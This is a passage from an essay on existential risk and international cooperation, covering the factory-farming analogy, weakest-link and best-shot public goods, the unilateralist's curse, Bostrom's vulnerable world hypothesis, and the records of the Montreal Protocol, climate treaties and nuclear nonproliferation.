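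By then, a draft law on hens had leaked. It would give existing egg farms 12 years to remove their cages, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*, so some could keep them until 2040, 19 years after the promise. The Commission planned to present the proposal on 9 December 2026, and governments and the European Parliament would still have to approve it. Britain has proposed removing its hen cages by 2032 but has not confirmed the date.

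The cost to the public is too small to explain this delay, at least for eggs. The Commission's draft estimates that egg prices would rise by about 0.53 per cent. Each egg would cost about 0.3 euro cents more to produce, so someone who eats 300 eggs a year would pay less than a euro more if farmers passed on the full increase. But 34.5 per cent of the EU's hens still live in cages, and their owners would have to pay for new barns. As Olson's theory predicts, a small group with a lot to lose may organise better than millions of people who each care a little.

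Some producers want a law for the same reason that Californian shoppers did. A Dutch pig farmer who keeps her sows out of cages told The Brussels Times (*End of Cage Age*) that she was competing against cheaper products from caged animals. A member of the European Parliament, writing in The Brussels Times (*From citizens' initiative to courtroom*), cites a poll in which 82 per cent of farmers said they would support going cage-free if they received enough public money and imports from less humane farms were limited. A campaign group paid for the poll. These farmers might cooperate under a common rule, but they would also expect others to bear much of the cost.

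The European case is more worrying for existential risk than the ballots are. Most of the public appeared to support the change, the Commission had the power to propose it, and the price increase was small, yet five years passed without a proposal. Such a delay could be disastrous if a new technology became dangerous within two or three years.

### Neither inevitable nor impossible

The argument also treats factory farming as a test that humanity has already failed. In *Not inevitable, not impossible*, an essay for the newsletter of the funder Open Philanthropy, Lewis Bollard (2025) rejects both this view and the opposite belief that moral progress or new technology will inevitably end factory farming. He thinks both beliefs lead to fatalism.

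To show that reform is possible, he describes how campaigners changed practices the industry had no plans to give up. By August 2025, 47 per cent of American hens and 62 per cent of European hens lived outside cages. France's largest chicken producer had promised better conditions for up to 400 million birds a year. Hatcheries used to kill almost all male chicks of egg-laying breeds, but for 28 per cent of Europe's hens they now identify the sex before the eggs hatch.

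Bollard doesn't think technology makes the end of factory farming inevitable either. Breeders have made chickens so efficient at turning feed into meat that substitutes struggle to compete on price. Even if advanced AI helped scientists grow cheap meat from cells, somebody would still have to persuade people to eat it and politicians not to ban it.

His examples have improved factory farming but haven't ended it anywhere. A cage-free hen may still spend her life in a crowded shed. But they show that people can change a large industry at low cost for the benefit of animals that can't reward them. The movement spends less than $300 million a year worldwide, about a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley say the US government spent on biosecurity in 2019.

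The small budget can support either side. It suggests that reform is slow because few people have tried very hard, so its pace may be weak evidence of what a serious effort would achieve. Krimsey could reply that this unwillingness to try is the problem, and that humanity may neglect existential risks in the same way.

### How much should the failure lower our confidence?

The evidential reading is a claim about probabilities, so we can test it with numbers. Suppose there are 200 species like ours, of which 100 can protect themselves from existential risks and 100 can't, and we don't know which kind we are. What we learn from the persistence of factory farming depends on how often each kind would still practise it.

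Suppose first that 80 per cent of the able species still have factory farms, compared with 90 per cent of the unable ones. That makes 80 able species and 90 unable ones, so a species that still has factory farms has an 80 in 170 chance, or 47 per cent, of being able to protect itself. This is only slightly below the 50 per cent we started with. If only 30 per cent of the able species still have them, the chance is 30 in 120, or 25 per cent.

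| Able species that still have factory farms | Unable species that still have them | New confidence, starting from 50% | New confidence, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 47% | 89% |
| 30% | 90% | 25% | 75% |

The argument therefore needs a reason to think that a species able to protect itself from existential risks would probably have ended factory farming by now. If nearly every species tolerates a moral disaster like this for a long time, we can't use it to predict which of them will survive, however terrible it is.

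Success would be more informative than failure in the first case. Only 20 of the able species and 10 of the unable ones have ended factory farming, so a species that has done so is 67 per cent likely to be able to protect itself. But if it succeeded simply by inventing cheaper, better-tasting meat, its success would be weak evidence that its members could make a sacrifice together.

The strength of the argument also depends on how long factory farming has lasted, and it spread mostly after the Second World War. Suppose an able species has a 50 per cent chance of ending it in any given century, and an unable species never does. If we start out 50 per cent confident that we are an able species, our confidence would fall to 38 per cent after 70 years of factory farming, because about 62 per cent of able species would still have it. After 200 years, our confidence would be 20 per cent. So the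 argument may be fairly weak now and much stronger in the 22nd century.

Nobody has a sample of species from which to estimate these percentages, so the most anyone can do is judge how similar the two problems are. The more the problems differ, the closer the two percentages should be.

### Is farming a fair test?

Critics of Krimsey's argument object that any unsolved problem could serve as the test. Someone could just as easily say that humanity should end war or poverty before trying to protect the far future. Suppose there are ten great problems, and a species able to protect itself has a 70 per cent chance of having solved each one by now. There is a 97 per cent chance that it has left at least one unsolved. Anyone who looks for an unsolved problem will therefore almost always find one, whether or not the species is able to protect itself. If we start out 50 per cent confident that it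 is able, finding one lowers our confidence only to 49 per cent.

Krimsey chose factory farming because its harm is easy to see and stopping it requires no scientific breakthrough, which isn't true of every great problem. Even so, it would be better to judge humanity on its whole record, including the problems it has solved.

A more serious objection is that extinction would kill the people who have to act, whereas animals bear almost all of the harm from factory farming and can neither vote nor pay. Woolley estimates that only about an eighth of what the median voter would pay for Proposition 12 was for that voter's own benefit. Shulman and Thornley's package against global catastrophes would be worth more to Americans than it cost, even if they counted only their own safety. People could support such a measure out of self-interest, although each would still rather others paid.

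Factory farming is a much closer analogy for precautions that mainly protect later generations, such as refuges, because future people, like farm animals, can't vote, pay or retaliate. If failure on farming predicts anything, it should predict that humanity will underfund such precautions. The result of Jacquet and colleagues' experiment, in which groups gave up on the oak trees, also supports this prediction.

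Hardly anyone welcomes human extinction, but many people think eating animals is acceptable. Someone who sees nothing wrong with factory farming isn't failing to cooperate by ignoring it. The vote in California does show some failure to cooperate over hens, because most voters wanted a result that their own shopping didn't produce. But there may be no majority in favor of similar rules for most of the meat industry.

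Ending factory farming would also mean changing what billions of people eat, while a few laboratories, companies or governments could reduce some existential risks by themselves. Many longtermists think the greatest danger will come within decades, so waiting for factory farming to end would use up much of the time available. This argument about timing counts against the advice to end factory farming first, but not against the claim that failing to end it is a bad sign for reducing existential risk.

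Defenders of the argument reply that there is little proof that people will act against their own interests on a large scale. AI companies would rather build systems they can control, which is reassuring, but they might not want this enough to delay a product. A precaution that benefits society can still leave the company that has to take it worse off. Farming shows that in such cases the people who profit from a harmful practice tend to keep it going, and most of the public tends to go along with them.

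The reply is fair as a warning, but people have sometimes made large sacrifices for others who had no vote. The historian Seymour Drescher has estimated that Britain lost about 5 per cent of its national income when it abolished slavery in its colonies. The number of enslaved people and the value of what each produced were still rising when slavery ended, which counts against Eric Williams's argument in the 1940s that abolition came because slavery was no longer profitable. Voters made a far smaller sacrifice in the Californian vote, but they knowingly raised the price of something most of them bought.

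Together, these differences suggest that many species able to save themselves would still have factory farms 70 years after inventing them. So the first row of the table is probably closer to the truth than the second when the danger threatens people alive today. Something closer to the second row is easier to defend for dangers that would affect only later generations.

### Does cruelty to animals make later failures more likely?

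On the causal reading, factory farming both reveals indifference and adds to it. People who eat meat have a reason not to think about what animals feel, and some experiments have found that eating meat leads people to attribute fewer mental capacities to animals. Krimsey thinks this habit makes it harder to extend concern to other beings, including future people and perhaps conscious machines. If so, ending factory farming would widen the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take into account. Krimsey also expects the change to last, because children who grew up without slaughterhouses would see them the way people now see witch trials.

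The experiments support only part of this account. They are about how people see animals, and they don't show that someone who starts to care about hens will also care more about people born 500 years from now. Both kinds of concern may come from a general sympathy, in which case encouraging one might not increase the other. One can also exist without the other. Nazi Germany passed a strict animal protection law in 1933, the year it opened its first concentration camps.

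How factory farming ends could also matter. If people gave it up for moral reasons, they might apply the same reasons elsewhere. If they switched to a cheaper substitute, they wouldn't have practised making a sacrifice, but they would no longer have a motive to deny that animals suffer, and their sympathy might grow afterwards. The change might also be temporary, since a ban that the public never really supported could be repealed as soon as food prices rose.

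Even if concern for animals leads people to care more about future people, that would probably take generations to change how governments behave, so it could do little about a pandemic or a war in the next 20 years. Spending money on vaccines or better laboratory safeguards looks much more promising for preventing extinction soon than spending the same money on ending factory farming.

The persistence of factory farming could have a larger effect on the quality of a long future. Krimsey worries partly that humanity will survive and go on treating other beings as it treats hens now. A civilisation that farmed far more animals than today, or mistreated as many conscious machines, might count as one of Ord's inescapable dystopias. Perfect cooperation among people wouldn't prevent this, because the victims would have no part in the agreement. Someone who expects that outcome has less reason to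 value humanity's survival, however well governments cooperate.

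## How many actors must cooperate for each kind of risk

Ending factory farming would require billions of people to change what they eat, but a single space agency might be able to deflect an asteroid. The number of actors needed depends on how individual efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three rules. Under the first, which economists usually assume, everyone's efforts are added together. Under the best-shot rule only the largest effort counts, and under the weakest-link rule only the smallest. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) argues that deflecting asteroids, limiting climate change and eradicating polio give countries different incentives.

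Suppose that each of 200 countries does its part with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others.

| What decides the outcome | Result with 200 countries |
|---|---|
| The best single effort | Almost certain success |
| The total effort | 99% of the full effort, on average |
| The weakest effort | 13% chance of success |

If 200 countries each have a 99 per cent chance of complying, independently of one another, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13 per cent. With ten countries it is 90 per cent. For 200 countries to reach 90 per cent, each would have to be 99.95 per cent reliable. The odds get worse if countries have to comply every year. Ten countries that are each 99 per cent reliable have only a 37 per cent chance of all complying for ten years in a row. The odds improve if countries tend to fail together, for example in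 the same recession, because the failures then fall in fewer years.

Best-shot goods tempt people most to free ride, even though the table makes these goods look easy. A country that neglects a best-shot good loses nothing if another country supplies it, whereas neglecting its part of a weakest-link good immediately reduces its own protection. In laboratory experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Weakest-link goods tend to fail for other reasons. One actor may be unable to afford its part, disagree about what is safe, or even want the catastrophe.

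### Asteroids and the best single effort

The United States has paid for most of the world's defence against asteroids. In 1998 Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and NASA announced in 2011 that astronomers had done so. In 2005 Congress set the same goal for asteroids of at least 140 metres, with a deadline of 2020. By 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of those. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for the rest, in 2027 at a cost of about $1.2 billion.

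NASA has also tested a way to move an asteroid. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit around a larger companion by 33 minutes. The mission cost about $325 million. In 2024 the European Space Agency launched a spacecraft called Hera to inspect the result, and it is due to arrive in late 2026. But no country keeps a spacecraft ready to launch at an asteroid that threatens Earth.

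With each life valued at $10 million, DART was worth its cost to Americans alone if it lowered the average American's chance of death by one in ten million. NASA also didn't need anyone else's cooperation. This explains why one country acted, but not why the deadline was missed, which had more to do with NASA's budget than with other countries' behaviour. Other rich countries could also have paid for a telescope, but each had a reason to wait for someone else to do it.

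Rich countries might have to share the cost of a larger project to deflect asteroids, as European governments did when they built the particle physics laboratory CERN. They might also disagree about how to use the system, because a push too weak to make an asteroid miss Earth could move the point of impact from one country to another.

### Greenhouse emissions and the total

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so warming depends on total global emissions. Barrett explains the incentives in a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The first cuts cost a country almost nothing, so it has reason to make them alone, though it will still stop too early. Its cuts can also push polluting industries into countries that have done less.

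Every country's emissions count, but China, the United States, India and the European Union together produce more than half of the world's greenhouse gases. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, had groups of six negotiate over £100, which represented both their wealth and their emissions. In most groups, two rich players started with £30 each and four poor ones with £10 each. Players said how much they wanted to keep, and in the first two rounds a group succeeded if these amounts added up to £60 or less. The target then became stricter, and a group that failed in all eight rounds kept only a tenth of its money.

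Groups that succeeded in the first two rounds had an average of 1.7 rich players who began by asking to keep no more than 60 per cent of their money, compared with 0.9 in the other groups. The number of poor players who did the same made no clear difference. Much of this is simple arithmetic, because two rich players who kept everything would use up the whole £60. However, the poor players asked to keep almost four percentage points more for each rich player who had cooperated in the previous round.

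### Smallpox and the weakest effort

A disease is eradicated only when every country is free of it. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease still killed 1.5 to 2 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

Foreign assistance for smallpox eradication came to about $100 million over ten years. Roughly a third was compulsory, with the WHO setting each country's share, and the rest was voluntary. The poor countries that still had smallpox paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders. Eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year.

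Barrett puts the benefits at 459 times the cost, counting only foreign assistance as a cost on the assumption that the affected countries would have spent their own money on controlling the disease anyway. If all of their spending is included too, the total cost is nearer $300 million and the ratio is about 150 to 1.

Eradicating smallpox saved the United States alone $150 million a year, mainly because it no longer had to vaccinate. It would have saved much more than it spent even if it had paid for all the foreign assistance itself. Yet voluntary contributions remained small even when smallpox survived only in the Horn of Africa. Governments had some reason to let others pay, but Barrett thinks many didn't understand how much they would gain.

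The campaign against smallpox succeeded partly because the disease has no animal host, doctors can recognise it easily, and the vaccine gives long-lasting protection. An earlier attempt to eradicate yellow fever failed because monkeys carried the virus. The last country with smallpox also has a strong incentive to eliminate it, because it can then stop vaccinating its people. Where a poor country couldn't afford to eliminate the disease, richer ones could pay, which is often the cheapest way to strengthen a weak link.

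The campaign also needed luck, including a break in Sudan's long civil war. The polio campaign has been less lucky. The WHO's members resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000, but the wild virus was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

In 2026 the only declared stocks of smallpox virus are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Most people alive today have never had the vaccine, so a deliberate release would be more dangerous than it would have been in 1967, and some governments stockpile vaccine in case it happens. Keeping the world free of smallpox now depends on the restraint of everyone who could obtain or recreate the virus.

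### When the most optimistic actor decides

People who mean well can also break this kind of restraint. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. Because one country is enough, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

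In their model, each actor estimates the value of a step with random error and takes the step if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, so the step is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the step is a good idea.

| Actors able to take the step | Chance that at least one takes it | Chance that a majority would vote for it |
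|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 15 | 93% | less than 0.1% |

None of these actors is selfish or biased towards action. A historical example is Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting and a "touch of home". Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy.

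- **Share evidence before acting.** This may settle the disagreement, but it is risky when the dangerous step is to reveal a discovery.
- **Allow for being the most optimistic.** In one of their examples, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1. For the harmful step in the table, that would cut the chance that somebody takes it from 50 to 9 per cent. If the step were actually worth +1, someone would still take it 94 per cent of the time.
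- **Let the group decide.** Actors can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or ask themselves how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would bring the risk back to 16 per cent, because only one person's mistake would matter.

Scientists have sometimes decided as a group whether to pursue risky research. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. National laws can't fully prevent risky research, because the country most optimistic about a technology is the one most likely to allow it.

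The same mathematics applies when any one actor can block a good idea. If an agreement is truly worth +1 and each of five well-meaning governments can veto it, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will do so by mistake. Requiring everyone's consent protects against reckless action but makes joint precautions harder to adopt.

The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history gives little support for conformity, and Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They add that strong past pressure to conform may have held back too many good ideas, in which case the curse did some good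 by offsetting that pressure.

The objection is persuasive for whistleblowing and most science, where people can usually recover from a mistake, but much weaker for steps that might cause extinction. Nobody would survive to record a unilateral act that ended humanity, so the historical record would look reassuring even if such acts were very dangerous.

### Pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence

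Existential risks don't each fit under a single rule, because different precautions against the same danger add up in different ways.

| Precaution | What decides the outcome | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a vaccine against a new pathogen | Best effort | One capable laboratory and someone to fund it |
| Never releasing an engineered pathogen | Weakest effort | Everyone able to make one |
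| Never starting a nuclear war | Weakest effort | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Never deploying a catastrophically unsafe AI system | Weakest effort | Every developer or user able to do so |

Barrett expects countries to spend too little on preventing bioterrorism and relatively more on limiting the damage. Each country receives only a fraction of the benefit of its own prevention efforts and can't rely on the others to stop an attack, but a vaccine stockpile protects the country that holds it, whatever the others do.

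For the other three precautions in the table, safety depends heavily on how many actors could cause the catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people, and they might destroy hundreds of cities. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, so only states have built one. A cheaper way to enrich uranium would increase the number of actors who could.

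Even with only nine nuclear-armed states, small yearly risks add up. If each state had a 99.9 per cent chance of not starting a nuclear war in any given year, there would be only a 64 per cent chance that all nine would refrain for 50 years. These figures are illustrative, and the real chances depend on incentives as well as the number of states. For example, missile submarines make a surprise attack less attractive because the victim could still retaliate. A new sensor that could track them might make war more likely even if no new country got the bomb.

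Preventing a catastrophe from engineered pathogens could require restraint from far more people. Bostrom compares two projects that each take five semi-skilled people a year. If one team built a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the other made a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, that team alone could cause a global catastrophe. The pathogen project might also be hard to detect, since ordinary medical research can use the same equipment and skills. The number of people capable of such a project rises as equipment gets cheaper and instructions spread.

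The number of actors who must cooperate to control advanced AI could start small and grow. Training the most capable systems takes huge data centres, which few companies can afford and which are hard to hide. But copying a finished system costs very little, so if one company published it or a thief stole it, many more people could use or modify it. Better training methods also let later developers match it with less computing power. Inspecting data centres can therefore help most while training is still expensive and before copies have spread.

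### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade, so devastation needn't be an existential catastrophe.

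He thinks three features of the present order would leave it exposed. States can't reliably stop individuals before they act, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have many different motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

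He first considers less drastic responses. Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible and, in his view, a catastrophe in itself. Persuading people to be less destructive would achieve little, because halving the number who want mass destruction would still leave thousands. He guesses that it would lower this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

The general solution would be to police almost everybody. In Nick Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers watch the footage and send police if necessary. At $140 a person, this would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, or roughly 1 per cent of world output. But policing citizens doesn't stop governments from fighting one another, so he says the world would also need global governance strong enough to hold states to their agreements.

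Whoever controlled such a system could use it to crush all opposition. A tyranny that could watch every potential rebel might last indefinitely, which would make it one of Ord's inescapable dystopias. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a black ball this century and universal surveillance would certainly stop it. If the surveillance had a 15 per cent chance of producing a permanent tyranny, and the two outcomes were equally bad, humanity would be safer without it. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance and world government pose serious dangers, but leaves those dangers almost entirely out of his paper.

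Surveillance would also have a weakest-link problem. If a pathogen released in any country could kill people worldwide, almost every country would have to run the system well. If 200 countries were each 99 per cent reliable, the chance of a gap in at least one would be 87 per cent. A world government could close the gaps, but it would give even more power to those running the surveillance.

In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson questions whether the danger is growing. He writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with weapons, germs or computer hacking, and he worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy. Even without such a trend, a black ball might appear without warning. But the mere possibility of one is a poor reason to build a system of control that people might never be able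 to dismantle.

Bostrom also suggests narrower measures that would reduce the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. Governments could vet the staff of certain biological laboratories and let a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of allowing anyone to buy a machine that makes it. These measures would give only partial protection, and people could evade them once the equipment became cheap enough to build at home. However, they would inconvenience thousands of researchers, whereas mass surveillance would monitor 8 billion people, and a government could reverse them if they proved unnecessary.

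## What past agreements on global dangers achieved

Governments have tried to limit several global dangers by treaty, with very mixed results. They have ended almost all production of ozone-destroying chemicals and kept the number of nuclear-armed states in single figures. But the world emits more greenhouse gas than it did when governments first agreed to limit emissions. How well an agreement worked depended largely on what each country gave up by complying, what it lost by staying out, and whether others could catch it cheating.

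### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet light, a cause of skin cancer. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss over Antarctica, known as the ozone hole. Two years later, about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments banned production in rich countries from 1996 and in poorer ones from 2010, with a few exceptions.

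Chemical companies had to give up a profitable product, and their customers had to pay for new equipment. The table shows a 1980s US government estimate, cited by Barrett, of what the treaty was worth to the United States. Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries also cut CFCs | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
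| Only the United States cuts CFCs | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

Cutting CFCs would have brought the United States benefits worth 65 times the cost even if it had acted alone, so it was never in a prisoner's dilemma. For a country with a hundredth of America's population and a hundredth of its CFC use, the cuts would cost a hundredth as much, or $210 million. But they would protect a hundredth as many people from a hundredth as much damage, so the benefit to its own citizens would be only a ten-thousandth as large, or about $137 million. Because that is less than the cost, the country would do better to leave the cuts to others.

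The treaty dealt with this by restricting trade. Members agreed not to buy CFCs, or products containing them, from countries that stayed out, and later not to sell CFCs to those countries either. Barrett argues that these restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. An example with made-up numbers shows how.

Suppose there are 101 similar countries. Joining costs a country 11, and its cuts bring a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. Joining therefore leaves it 10 worse off whatever the others do, although each would gain 90 if all of them joined. Now suppose members restrict trade with non-members, and each country loses 0.2 for every country on the other side of the divide. The next table leaves out the benefit of other countries' cuts, which a country receives whether or not it joins.

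| How many of the other 100 have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 75 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 |

Joining the Montreal Protocol was cheaper for a country than staying out only once more than 75 others had joined, so the treaty could have failed for lack of early members. The negotiators reduced this danger by delaying the treaty's start until at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it. A government could therefore ratify early without having to make the cuts almost alone.

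A threat to restrict trade works only if members would carry it out. Barrett thinks they would have done so in this case, because factories could otherwise have moved to non-member countries and undone the cuts. Since almost every country joined, members rarely had to restrict trade.

The restrictions could also have forced poor countries into a treaty that left them worse off than before. In the example, a country that didn't care about ozone would join to avoid losing 20 but would still lose more than 10. China and India stayed out at first and joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay poorer ones for the extra cost of switching. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out much of the work, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains. Poorer countries also had ten more years to comply.

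Good substitutes kept the costs down, but companies hadn't finished developing them when governments signed the treaty. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

Governments report their own production, but scientists can check those reports by measuring the air. In 2018, researchers found that emissions of one of the main CFCs had been rising since 2012, even though countries reported making almost none. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities then closed illegal factories, and emissions fell sharply by 2019.

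The ozone layer is slowly recovering. The 2024 Antarctic ozone hole was shallower than the 1990–2020 average, according to the *Ozone and UV Bulletin* (2025) from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The 2025 hole was also small and closed early. Ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025)). Winds and temperatures change the hole's size from year to year, so the chemist A. R. Ravishankara warns in Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts* that "One year does not make a trend". The fall in CFCs is much better evidence that the treaty worked.

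### Kyoto, Paris and the cost of restraint

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries promised to cut their average greenhouse gas emissions between 2008 and 2012 to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30 per cent of the shortfall. But it could bargain for an easier target for that period or refuse to take part.

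The countries that stayed met their combined target, partly because industry in eastern Europe had collapsed after communism ended. Global emissions still grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). That adds up to a rise of about half.

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly every country pledges to meet a climate target, but each chooses its own and faces no penalty for missing it. This lets a country choose a target that requires no effort. For example, Turkey could meet its 2035 target without any new policies, according to a UN report covered in Yeniçağ's *BM 2026 İklim Raporu* (2026).

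The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published that report in October 2026. The table compares the latest pledges with the cuts needed to limit warming, using UNEP's summary as reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

| | Cut from 2025 emissions by 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries fully carry out their latest pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Warming probably stays below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
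| Warming passes 1.5°C but has about an even chance of returning there by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as in 2024. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 raised theirs by 7.2 billion. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. If countries met their pledges and then made similar efforts, warming would be 2.6°C, and if they also met their longer-term net-zero promises, it would be about 2.1°C (Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026)).

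The Paris Agreement may still have helped. When governments adopted it in 2015, the world was heading for 3 to 3.5°C of warming, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. In 2025, UNEP credited the treaty with a "pivotal" role in lowering these projections, Carbon Brief reported. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, and solar power was already getting cheaper before it was adopted. The latest projections are worse than the previous year's, partly because the United States has left the agreement, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's.

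Montreal's trade restrictions would be difficult to copy in a climate treaty. Only some products contained CFCs, but almost all traded goods take energy to make. Banning trade with countries outside the treaty would hurt its members so badly that outsiders might not believe the threat. A narrower measure is more credible, such as the carbon charge that the European Union began to apply in 2026 to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods. Foreign producers can lower the charge by polluting less, but the charge does not affect most of their countries' emissions.

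### Could cheap energy replace an agreement?

The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg thinks that no enforced international agreement will solve climate change, because some governments will always do better by free riding. His *Does Homo Sapiens Need a Recipe for Survival?* (2024) argues that the only feasible solution is clean energy so cheap that its owner wouldn't mind if everyone else used it without paying. His main hope is nuclear fusion, which he thinks is very unlikely to be cheap and widespread this century. He doesn't expect climate change to cause extinction, but he compares the coming centuries to Europe between 1315 and 1648, when famine, plague and war repeatedly killed large parts of the population.

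But clean energy doesn't have to be that cheap to change what countries do. Suppose a government is choosing between a coal plant and a clean one.

1. The coal plant would cause $300 million of climate damage worldwide, of which the country itself would suffer 5 per cent, or $15 million.
2. If the clean plant costs $100 million more, the government will build the coal plant unless an agreement gives it a reason not to.
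3. If the clean plant costs only $10 million more, the government will build it without an agreement.
4. If coal smoke would also cause $40 million of illness among the country's own people, the government should be willing to pay up to $55 million more for the clean plant.

An agreement therefore has to achieve less each time the price falls. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts made when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. In 2025, renewable sources supplied 33.8 per cent of the world's electricity, more than coal for the first time. UNEP estimates that solar and wind avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, equal to about 7 per cent of actual greenhouse gas emissions.

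Governments helped to make this energy cheap. Germany paid generous prices for solar power when it was still expensive, and China supported the factories that later made panels for much of the world. Countries can cooperate by paying to make emissions cuts cheaper, as DuPont's customers did once the Montreal Protocol guaranteed a market for substitutes, though Rosenberg may well be right that countries won't force one another to make expensive cuts. So far, making this energy cheaper has slowed the growth in emissions without reversing it, and emissions from burning fossil fuels rose again in 2025.

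### Nuclear weapons

A country that gives up nuclear weapons may become weaker relative to its rivals, a risk it does not face when it gives up CFCs. Even so, nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. All members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, those five promise to work towards disarmament, and all members may share civilian nuclear technology. A country also benefits if its neighbours do not acquire nuclear weapons, and many countries rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection.

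Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members don't divert nuclear material to weapons. They failed to find Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and many countries later accepted wider inspections.

In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2026, nine have them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty isn't the only reason the number is so small. Many members never wanted a bomb, and American pressure stopped some that did, such as South Korea and Taiwan.

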